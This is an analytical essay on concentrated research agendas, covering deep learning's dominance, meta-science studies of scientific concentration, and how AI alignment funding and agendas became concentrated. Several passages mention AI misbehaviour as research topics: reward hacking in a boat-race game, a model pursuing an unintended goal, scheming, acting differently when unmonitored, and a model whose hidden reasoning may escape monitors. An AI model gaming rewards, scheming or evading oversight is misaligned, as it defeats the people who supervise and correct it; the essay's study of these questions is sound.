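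The paper lists several risks of relying on one design, including the loss of alternative methods, models that are harder to understand, and more power for the few organisations that can build them. A weakness in a single widely used model could also affect many applications at once. The paper does not measure how often these risks have caused harm. They would remain even if the dominant design were the most accurate one available.

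### The critics' forecasts and the results

Many critics went further and predicted that deep learning would stall. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that progress required combining networks with symbolic methods. In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. Most of the 475 respondents worked at universities.

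The survey also shows that doubts about scaling were widespread in the field. String theory's defenders could argue that physicists showed their confidence in the theory by choosing to work on it. In AI, however, much of the work followed an approach that most of the researchers surveyed did not expect to reach the field's original goal.

Results since then have gone against the pessimists. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI visual puzzles to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which he considered a weakness of deep learning. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

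That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's Claude model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is stronger evidence than a test score because the problem was still open, so no one could have trained a model on the answer.

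These results refute the claim that systems built on deep learning cannot reason through new and difficult problems. They do not settle the broader AAAI question, because researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence.

### Are reasoning models part of the same framing?

Whether the critics of scaling were wrong also depends on what counts as scaling. Until about 2023, scaling mainly meant training larger models to predict more text. This raised scores on the first version of ARC-AGI only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. At the end of 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. Chollet called o3 a real breakthrough and said that more computing power alone would not have got the same result from an older model.

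A model trained to predict text learns to imitate its training data, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts, such as a program that passes its tests or a correct answer. This can lead the model to methods that nobody wrote down.

These systems are still large neural networks, mostly transformers. They still start from a model trained on text, run on the same kinds of chips, and improve with more computing power. Longer reasoning is another way to use that power. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high ARC-AGI score.

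The critics were partly right if the framing is "predict more text with a larger model", because progress on these puzzles needed a new training method. If the framing is the broader "train large neural networks with as much computing power as possible", reasoning models belong to it and their success counts in its favour. The broader definition fits the complaint about monoculture better, since the same companies, chips and skills dominated before and after reasoning models arrived. It also fits the AAAI survey, because these models were already among the "current approaches" when it appeared in 2025.

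### What success does not show

The strongest remaining criticism is that deep learning's success does not show that the alternatives would have failed, because no rival has had comparable money, data and computing power. Koch and Peterson, who criticize the monoculture, say that other methods could not use GPUs and large data sets to the same extent. That explains why deep learning won with the hardware of 2012, but it is little evidence of how other methods might have performed with chips and software designed for them.

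A neglected method probably would not have produced equally capable systems sooner. Support vector machines and similar methods had the advantage before 2012 and lost it in open competition. Critics have a better case about other goals. The field might have made more progress on learning from little data, and on making decisions that people can follow, if it had rewarded that work. Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence, and they think no one can answer whether such concentration is better or worse for knowledge overall.

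Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise a related problem in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning would tend to produce such a gap because it works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. The ARC-AGI puzzle solutions and the Riemann proof can both be checked, so they are weak evidence of how well AI does open-ended work such as setting a research agenda or advising a government. The gap may close if researchers find good ways to reward open-ended work. If they do not, and they keep relying on scores from checkable tasks, they could be slow to notice what their systems do badly.

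Some of deep learning's successes also depended on older ideas that other researchers had continued to develop. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a traditional search through possible moves. Lean, which some deep learning systems use to check their proofs, applies explicit logical rules, much as early symbolic programs did. Even someone confident that deep learning is the best approach therefore has a reason to support several.

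### Who pays for alternatives?

Governments could once redirect AI research by changing what they funded, as DARPA did in the 1980s, but they now have much less influence. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Klinger and colleagues warn that public money for neglected methods may have little effect when private spending is that large. They add that officials would struggle to judge which unusual ideas to fund and would be tempted to back whatever already works.

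Small laboratories have trouble filling the gap. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so a simple idea may need an expensive experiment to get published. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers state what behaviour an idea predicts and test for it in the smallest suitable model, which would cost far less than competing for a record score.

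Some money goes to alternatives. DARPA has a programme that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is paying for new kinds of AI hardware. Private investors have also backed prominent dissenters. Chollet co-founded a company called Ndea in 2025 to build systems that write short programs to explain what they observe. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start a company that trains models to predict how the physical world behaves. Both companies still use deep learning, so they add variety within it more than they compete with it.

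## What studies across many fields find about concentrated research

Famous cases can't show how often concentrated research does harm, so some researchers have gathered data on thousands of topics without selecting for those that ended badly. They measured whether outsiders enter a topic, which work gets attention and whether findings replicate. These data can't show whether a particular field chose the wrong approach, because nobody knows what the neglected approach would have achieved. Simulations avoid that problem because the modeller decides in advance which approach is better, but they use simulated scientists rather than real ones.

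### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences, using 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Because the timing of a leading researcher's death has little to do with how well their topic is going, it is easier to tell which later changes the death caused.

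The study covered 3,076 small subfields, each made up of the papers that a medical database rated as most similar to one of a deceased star's late papers. Azoulay and his co-authors compared these subfields with 31,142 others built in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They needed this comparison because activity in a subfield usually rises and then falls, whether or not a star dies.

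After a star scientist died, papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose 8.6%. Because the co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, a subfield lost about two papers from them and gained about eight from other people for every 100 papers. The total rose about 5%, which could be due to chance, so the clearer change was in who did the work. Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before and drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in medicine and biology rose about 38%, but the number in the bottom three quarters by citations showed no clear change.

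Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because challenging a famous expert looked unpromising. Stars blocking their rivals, which critics of dominant framings often suspect, was probably not the main cause, because only three of the 452 stars had sat on a government grant panel in their last five years, and only another three had edited a journal. Newcomers also seemed to avoid subfields where everyone worked on nearly the same thing. Among the subfields of the most eminent stars, papers by outsiders rose by 22% where the existing work was more varied and by 7% where it was more uniform, though this difference was not statistically significant.

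These results don't show that the stars had held science back overall. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they must have written less about other subjects, and the study could not establish whether that shift was worthwhile. Their papers rarely overturned earlier findings. The results also concern individual stars rather than framings, in subfields that averaged fewer than 80 papers, so they may not apply to a whole discipline organised around one idea.

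### Large fields and famous papers

If newcomers avoid topics with a dominant person, they might also struggle in fields with a dominant set of papers. To look for this, Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied how citations changed with the number of papers published in a subject each year. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers across 241 subjects.

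One of their measures is the rank correlation between a subject's 50 most cited papers in one year and the next. It is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also measure whether a paper is "disruptive", meaning that later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the top 50 from year to year | 0.25 | 0.74 |
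| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |

The last row covers only the few papers that got that far. In a small field, a good paper could gain readers slowly until it became a standard reference, but in a very large field, papers that did not succeed almost at once rarely succeeded later. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face thousands of new papers judge each by its relation to a few that everyone knows. Authors then have to relate their work to those famous papers, which brings the famous papers still more citations.

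This is an association, and causation could run the other way. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a small field may try several directions until it finds a fruitful one, and may then grow because of that success. Kuhn would have expected this pattern. Field size still mattered after they adjusted for the passage of time, but that does not rule out this explanation. A stable list of famous papers also does not prove that a field has one framing, since the list can include work from rival camps.

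### Why researchers study the same genes

Citations show which papers scientists consider important, but not whether their attention is misplaced. Human genes are a better check because we have a nearly complete list of them and some independent evidence about which ones matter. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers had been published on each gene. They used 430 properties of the genes and their products, such as length, electric charge and how much of the product cells make. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes and tested it on the rest.

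The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, and the correlation was almost as high using only 15 of the properties. Researchers had long suspected that these properties affect how easily scientists can study a gene with older laboratory methods. The correlation rose to 0.87 when the model included research on the equivalent genes in animals and other organisms. Early discovery also had a lasting influence. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

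Heavily studied genes tend to be more important. The most studied ones were three to five times as likely as the least studied to be linked to human traits or to be genes that people can hardly do without. But medical importance explains only part of the pattern. A gene's known links to disease predicted its NIH funding with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.70 for the model based on the gene's properties and research history. Even the 0.43 probably overstates the role of medical importance, because scientists find more disease links for the genes they study most.

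The main weakness is that prediction does not establish cause. A protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to study but may also do more in the body. Still, difficulty no longer seems to be the whole explanation. About 27% of genes had never received a full paper's worth of attention, and for 83% of those, Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could guide an experiment. A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that scientists leave out neglected genes when they summarise and write up the results of large experiments, and that follow-up studies do not return to them. This is good evidence that scientists choose some of their research out of habit, though a habit of studying certain genes is much narrower than a framing of what causes a disease.

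### Do close-knit groups produce less reliable findings?

Researchers who work together and use the same methods can repeat one another's mistakes. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this with 51,292 published claims that a drug makes a gene more or less active. They compared the claims with a large programme of experiments run by robots, which had tested many of the same drugs regardless of what had been published. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction. About half of the claims would match by chance alone.

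To compare research communities, they took 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results were consistent across different conditions. For each claim they measured centralisation, which is high when a few people wrote most of the papers. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralised (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). If, for example, the least centralised claims replicated 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), the most centralised would replicate about 52% of the time (odds of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 to 1).

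A claim supported only by a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper, even if many papers supported it. Many papers by the same people were therefore weak evidence for a claim. Yet centralised communities looked more certain, because two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not.

The study cannot show that centralisation caused the errors. Close-knit groups might choose harder questions, or drugs whose effects vary more between cell types. The robots' experiments are also an imperfect standard, since only 41% of the effects they measured were consistent across conditions. A claim about one drug and one gene is also much easier to check than a claim about what causes Alzheimer's disease or how gravity works. The result does support a modest rule for judging any dominant framing,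 which is to count the independent groups that support it instead of the papers.

### How honest researchers can settle on the worse option

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how a field can abandon the better of two methods even if everyone is honest and reasons well. Its model, adapted from the work of two economists, concerns an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better, then shares the results. Research on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so once everyone returns to the old treatment, they learn nothing more about whether the new one is better.

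Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A to D. Only C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so only they test it. Suppose it is better, but both their trials go badly. A trial has a 40% chance of going badly if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each bad trial multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

D starts with a probability of 0.66, which is odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. After both trials the odds are 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The table gives the same calculation for everyone and shows what they would have believed if C and D had not shared their results.

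| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before the trials | After sharing both results | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share their results, all four end up below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again and the field keeps the worse one for good. The chance that both trials go badly is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they don't share, D would still favour the new treatment and run at least one more trial, which might correct the mistake.

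Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations for each of several communication networks. Communities in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results found the better treatment more often than communities in which everyone saw all the results. They also took much longer to find it, because all results, including favourable ones, spread more slowly.

The history of neural networks partly fits this model. By the late 1960s the main American groups had tried and failed to train networks with several layers, and they could not learn from their later work on symbolic programs whether another attempt would succeed. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success, as doctors do when they count recoveries, whereas supporters of rival framings often disagree about that too.

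### When the effect disappears

Zollman's result depends on the two methods being almost equally good. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-examines simulations in which the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. It also tests larger differences, with ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round. When the new method worked 51% of the time, limiting communication improved the chance of finding the better method by less than two percentage points. At 52.5% it made no difference, because communities nearly always found the better method with or without the limit.

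The reason is how often chance produces misleading results. If the better method works 50.1% of the time, nearly half of all batches of 1,000 trials will have 500 or fewer successes, and so give it no support. If it works 52.5% of the time, only about one batch in 20 will be misleading, and the other researchers' results will quickly outweigh it.

The benefit also shrinks as the community or the amount of data grows, and the delay gets worse in larger communities. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, communities that shared everything were right 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Communities in which researchers saw only two neighbours were always right but took 1,977 rounds.

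Keeping results secret would therefore be a poor general policy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a field can get the same protection if some stubborn researchers keep testing the less popular method, or if everyone demands more data before giving it up. They are also unsure which real fields resemble the model. The 2012 ImageNet contest did not, since AlexNet's error rate was 11 percentage points lower than its nearest rival's, a gap too large to mistake for luck. A field is more at risk if it has few researchers, small or rare experiments, and rival approaches whose results are hard to tell apart.

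### The 2026 simulation of shared advice

In Zollman's model, researchers have only two options. In the August 2026 simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, 100 simulated researchers each made 20 yes-or-no choices, which allowed over a million strategies. An AI system could advise them on ten of the choices. In its simplest form, it told everyone to copy those ten from whoever was doing best at the time.

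This advice can fail if the best options for the ten choices depend on the other ten. Suppose the most successful laboratory studies mice and uses an analysis method that suits mice. A laboratory that studies fish gains nothing from copying the method and loses the time spent trying it. Fazelpour and colleagues measured how separate the two halves of the problem were, on a scale where 1 means completely separate. At 0.8 or above, moderate use of the system improved the final results. At 0.7 or below, moderate use made little difference, and heavy use made the results worse.

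The advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. Variety fell most on separable problems, where the advice often helped, and less on tangled ones, where it tended to be useless or harmful. A measured loss of diversity, such as a fall in the number of topics a field studies, therefore does not by itself show that the field is worse off.

The system was riskier for more skilled communities. When researchers could each explore only five of the 20 choices on their own, it filled gaps and left the community slightly better off. When they could each explore 15, it brought early gains, but these often turned into losses because everyone settled on one strategy too soon.

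Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. Recommending a randomly chosen strategy from the top tenth of researchers helped only on separable problems. Tailoring the advice to each researcher's other choices helped on almost all problems, and it preserved variety if researchers did not use it too often. But the tailored system used exact information about how much each change would improve a researcher's results, which no real adviser has.

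The simulated researchers had a similar advantage, since they could see immediately whether a change had helped and reject it if it hadn't. Real scientists may need years to find out, so bad advice would probably harm them more than it did the simulated researchers. The simulation also leaves out the pressures that critics of string theory and amyloid complained about most. Its researchers never need a grant or a job, and they lose nothing by working on something unpopular.

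## How alignment research came to concentrate, 2000 to 2026

Alignment research grew from one small institute, which hoped to solve the problem with mathematics. Researchers need grants and jobs, and few organisations provide them. In 2025 one donor, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November), supplied nearly three-quarters of the known philanthropic money for AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse and policy. A handful of AI companies employ many of the best-known alignment researchers and control access to the most capable models.

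### Two ways to divide the problem

One common way to split alignment into subproblems is to separate outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right training goal, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the model to adopt it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms in 2019.

Two experiments with video games show the difference between outer and inner failures. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a program for its score in a boat race, and the boat circled endlessly, hitting the same targets without finishing. This was an outer failure because the reward was wrong. In a later experiment, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. The program had learned a different goal even though the reward was right, which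 is an inner failure.

Someone who worries mainly about outer alignment will study how to capture human preferences, or how people can supervise work that is too hard for them to check (scalable oversight). A researcher concerned with inner alignment will look inside models for unintended goals, or test whether models behave differently when given cues that nobody is monitoring them.

Splitting alignment into outer and inner problems can also hide options. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the split turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones, because a reward can produce good behaviour without perfectly describing it. Praise can help make a child honest, although "get praise" would be a bad goal for the child to adopt. If Turner is right, researchers who seek both a perfect goal and its exact adoption are trying to solve more than they need to.

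Another split is between choosing whose values an AI system should serve and engineering it to serve them, a distinction the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew in 2020. It steers the first task towards philosophers and the public, and the second towards machine learning engineers. Because engineering results are easier to measure, a funder who accepts the split may put off the question of values or leave it to the companies.

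Some companies work on both. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a page about its research team, lists training methods and tests alongside work on the "ideal persona" for its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the field's largest donor to help design Claude's character. In 2023, Anthropic also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. The resulting model was as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias.

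The two parts are hard to separate in practice. If engineers train a model on people's ratings, they have already given the raters a say in its values.

### One institute and a theory of agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 under another name. Its researchers came to believe that nobody could safely build a very capable AI without first understanding what an ideal reasoner would do. They called their mathematical work on this question agent foundations.

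One of its results concerns two programs that can read each other's code. Each must cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate". This looks circular, but a theorem in logic resolves it:

1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If C has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true.
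3. The programs can therefore prove that if C has a proof, C is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself.
5. So C has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

In 2014, MIRI's researchers and their collaborators published a result showing that short programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate without trust or repeated dealings. The result depends on those proofs, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do.

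MIRI deliberately worked on simplified problems like this. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that Nate Soares of MIRI described its research in 2015 as a search for what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were much easier. Ngo also understands that MIRI meant to use its theory to build a general AI itself. That plan made sense only if theory could progress faster than the engineers who were scaling up neural networks.

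### The turn to existing neural networks

By 2016 some researchers doubted they had time to wait for a theory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper led by Dario Amodei, listed problems people could study in ordinary machine learning systems. Paul Christiano, who had helped write some of the agent foundations papers, argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, built without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence.

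Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Engineers then train the main model to produce high-scoring answers. This deals with part of outer alignment, since nobody has to write down what a good answer is. It fails where raters make mistakes, because the model learns to produce the answers they prefer.

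The method produced results quickly. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Work on agent foundations had no comparable measure of success.

Grants followed the new direction. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat, university groups almost $10 million, and MIRI $3.75 million, about 9% of that year's money. In its public account of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister.

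Both friendship and a prediction about AI contributed to the shift. Ngo, although a critic, accepts that the prediction came true, because AI has advanced enormously without new insight into intelligence. But he thinks Christiano's way of posing the choice hid the option of using a theory of intelligence to align networks that engineers had built without one.

### Interpretability and evaluations inside the companies

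Alignment researchers needed good models to study, and the best ones belonged to companies. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a university could afford. Companies quickly expanded their work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, and on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

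Companies also influence what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its harms.

Interpretability shows how quickly a few teams can redirect a subfield. Anthropic's team had long tried to explain fully how models work by breaking them down into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now gives priority to research likely to improve safety within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were showing promise. The work had also become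 more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss something dangerous. Lindsey adds that the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems with measurable results, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams gave good reasons, and dropping a disappointing goal is a response to evidence. But with two of the largest teams moving the same way, fewer people will be working on a full account of how a network works if one turns out to be necessary, and those who remain may have less access to the best models.

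### How concentrated was the field in 2025 and 2026?

The best public figures on funding come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists the main philanthropic donors. The percentages are shares of the listed total.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (73%) | $1 billion (56%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $350 million (20%) |
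| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million (14%) |
| All others listed | about $91 million (17%) | about $183 million (10%) |

The effective number of donors (1/H) was about 1.8 in 2025 and would rise to 2.7 in 2026. These figures are rough. Many are guesses, some money appears twice because donors fund one another, and the list omits spending by governments and AI companies. The 2026 column is especially doubtful because Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If that giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts held, Coefficient Giving's share would be about 34%.

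Not all of this money goes to alignment. Coefficient Giving says its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 amount is about two-fifths of the bulletin's figure for that year, and the rest covers work such as policy and training.

Coefficient Giving says it funds a range of approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) doubts that this is enough. He says concentration should be judged by whether anyone else could replace the main donor if it withdrew, and that for many grantees nobody could. He has heard organisations ask in strategy meetings, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A grantee who asks this may drop an unusual idea before the donor sees it.

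Lewars runs a firm that advises other donors, so he would benefit if people took his advice. He also sets out the case against it, which is that new foundations might hire from the same small circle and that having more independent donors raises the chance that one of them will fund something dangerous.

The share of researchers at companies is harder to estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A reader listed organisations missing from that analysis, and its author promised to add them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates upper limits for the share of staff on safety teams at five large AI companies, ranging from 1% to 5%. At a company with 4,000 employees, 5% would be 200 people, or a third of the estimated technical field.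 The true share of researchers at companies could be modest or more than half.

How alignment research is spread across agendas is also uncertain. The *Shallow Review* lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address the difficulty of building a system that accepts correction or shutdown. Among papers on testing models, it lists 34 on capabilities, 13 on how well models act on their own, and 11 on what models know about their own situation.

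These counts give an agenda with two people the same weight as one with fifty. They also depend on how the field is divided. Arb Research's review, which Coefficient paid for, took its list of problems from one researcher's 2023 post. Another list, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, puts learning human values and scalable oversight in separate categories, though both belong largely to outer alignment. Arb admits that it mostly finds work that people can already write papers about, so its review is likely to miss the early, unusual ideas that critics say the field neglects.

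### Working where the light is

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a street light because he can see there. Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, says that most of the field works on easy problems instead of those that might determine whether humanity survives.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines Alice, who works on getting a model to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob chooses an easier problem, gets results, and keeps his funding. This can happen without the researchers or their funders being foolish or biased. If 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and 60% of the first group and 20% of the second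 give up each year, then after three years about three people remain on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones.

Wentworth thinks companies add to this effect, because an executive who wants to build powerful AI will prefer advisers whose theories allow it. He also thinks researchers avoid hard problems when they can't see how to begin, and find excuses afterwards. He blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks progress takes roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and that people with that skill should form a largely separate community.

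The selection argument is strong, but it can't show that the field chose the wrong problems. Wentworth acknowledges that the model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes they mostly are not, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His claim about flinching is weaker because he treats any reason a researcher gives as a possible excuse.

Researchers who monitor models' written reasoning, or limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do, would answer that their work might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can prove it in advance. The disagreement is largely about how AI will fail. Practical work on current models is sensible if serious failures give warnings that people can learn from, but Wentworth's complaint carries more weight if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

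### Did alignment research speed up AI?

Ngo criticizes how the field used its influence. He calls the problem "pragmatic alignment", meaning that people accepted almost any argument that a project would help AI go well, and rarely challenged those who misused such arguments. According to Ngo, Amodei justified scaling up OpenAI's language models partly by saying that safety researchers needed stronger models. Researchers motivated by alignment also built WebGPT, a model that could search the web, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

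Christiano has defended the work on human feedback because he thinks it mattered little to ChatGPT's success, and that holding back would only have led to faster, more abrupt progress later. Ngo replies that people used the argument about holding back to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, until little was left that could slow later progress. He also rejects the defence that someone else would have built the same systems, because the most likely rivals were often led by people who also gave alignment as their reason.

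A simpler explanation is that improving AI may have been much easier than aligning it, and that warning people about powerful AI was bound to make some of them want to build it. If so, the field could have behaved well and still had this effect. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether faster progress was bad overall. He argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not be trusted with great power. This is a fair test, although it relies on his judgement of what would have happened without them.

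He criticises himself too. He found that he had once downvoted a post that criticised the field's silence about AI companies, and thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of strategies that may repeat old mistakes, including trusting Anthropic too much and building automated alignment researchers. Like Wentworth, he favours research on agent foundations, so both men are partly arguing for their own subject.

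### Insularity and narrow worldviews

The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, makes a different criticism, that many researchers live near one another, take money from the same donors, and publish on LessWrong, an online forum, without outside review. When David Krueger of the University of Montreal asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

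The same few programmes also train many newcomers. Coefficient first funded what became MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, with a $250,000 grant in 2019. The first group had five fellows, and recent groups have had about 100. More than 80% of former fellows now work full-time in AI safety.

Insular research groups can misinterpret their evidence. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. Committed researchers read too much into what the apes did, and the paper warns that a close-knit group already worried about AI could make the same mistake, though it does not say that the danger is imaginary.

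Closeness has benefits too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that waiting three months for a conference is like waiting three years in other fields. Academic review of AI papers is also often poor. These are good reasons to publish quickly, but not to avoid outside critics once the work is public.

Some writers in effective altruism argue that personal networks only partly explain the field's narrowness. They say funders also prefer projects whose results they can specify in advance, and so treat alignment mainly as a matter of control. On this view, proposals to strengthen democracy, or to raise AI systems to care about people rather than obey rules, lose funding because they look vague. This is plausible for the democracy proposals, since a citizens' assembly is hard to evaluate as an alignment project. It is less convincing for the proposals about raising AI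 systems, now that a leading company pays people to shape its model's character.

The critics also disagree about the remedy. Transformer calls for alignment researchers to engage more with outsiders, while Wentworth wants people working on the hard problems to keep mostly to themselves.

### Is the field more varied than its critics say?

Defenders point out that alignment researchers have never agreed for long. Christiano and Amodei knew Yudkowsky's arguments and rejected many of them. Stuart Russell, who founded an alignment centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, came from mainstream AI. Others joined the field despite disliking MIRI's approach. Russell's work on learning human preferences, Christiano's on human feedback and MIRI's on ideal agents start from quite different ideas of what a solution would look like.

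Theory has also survived. Wentworth himself praises ILIAD, a recent conference where he met many people making progress on what he considers the hard problems. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, donors are also becoming more varied, although one of the largest new donors owns a big stake in OpenAI.

This is good evidence against the claim that the whole field thinks alike. It is weaker evidence against the complaint that resources are concentrated, because people can disagree widely while most of the money and the best models go to a few kinds of work. The published figures count donors, people and papers separately, so they cannot show how much support each framing gets. Measuring that would require counting staff and spending by agenda, including inside the companies.

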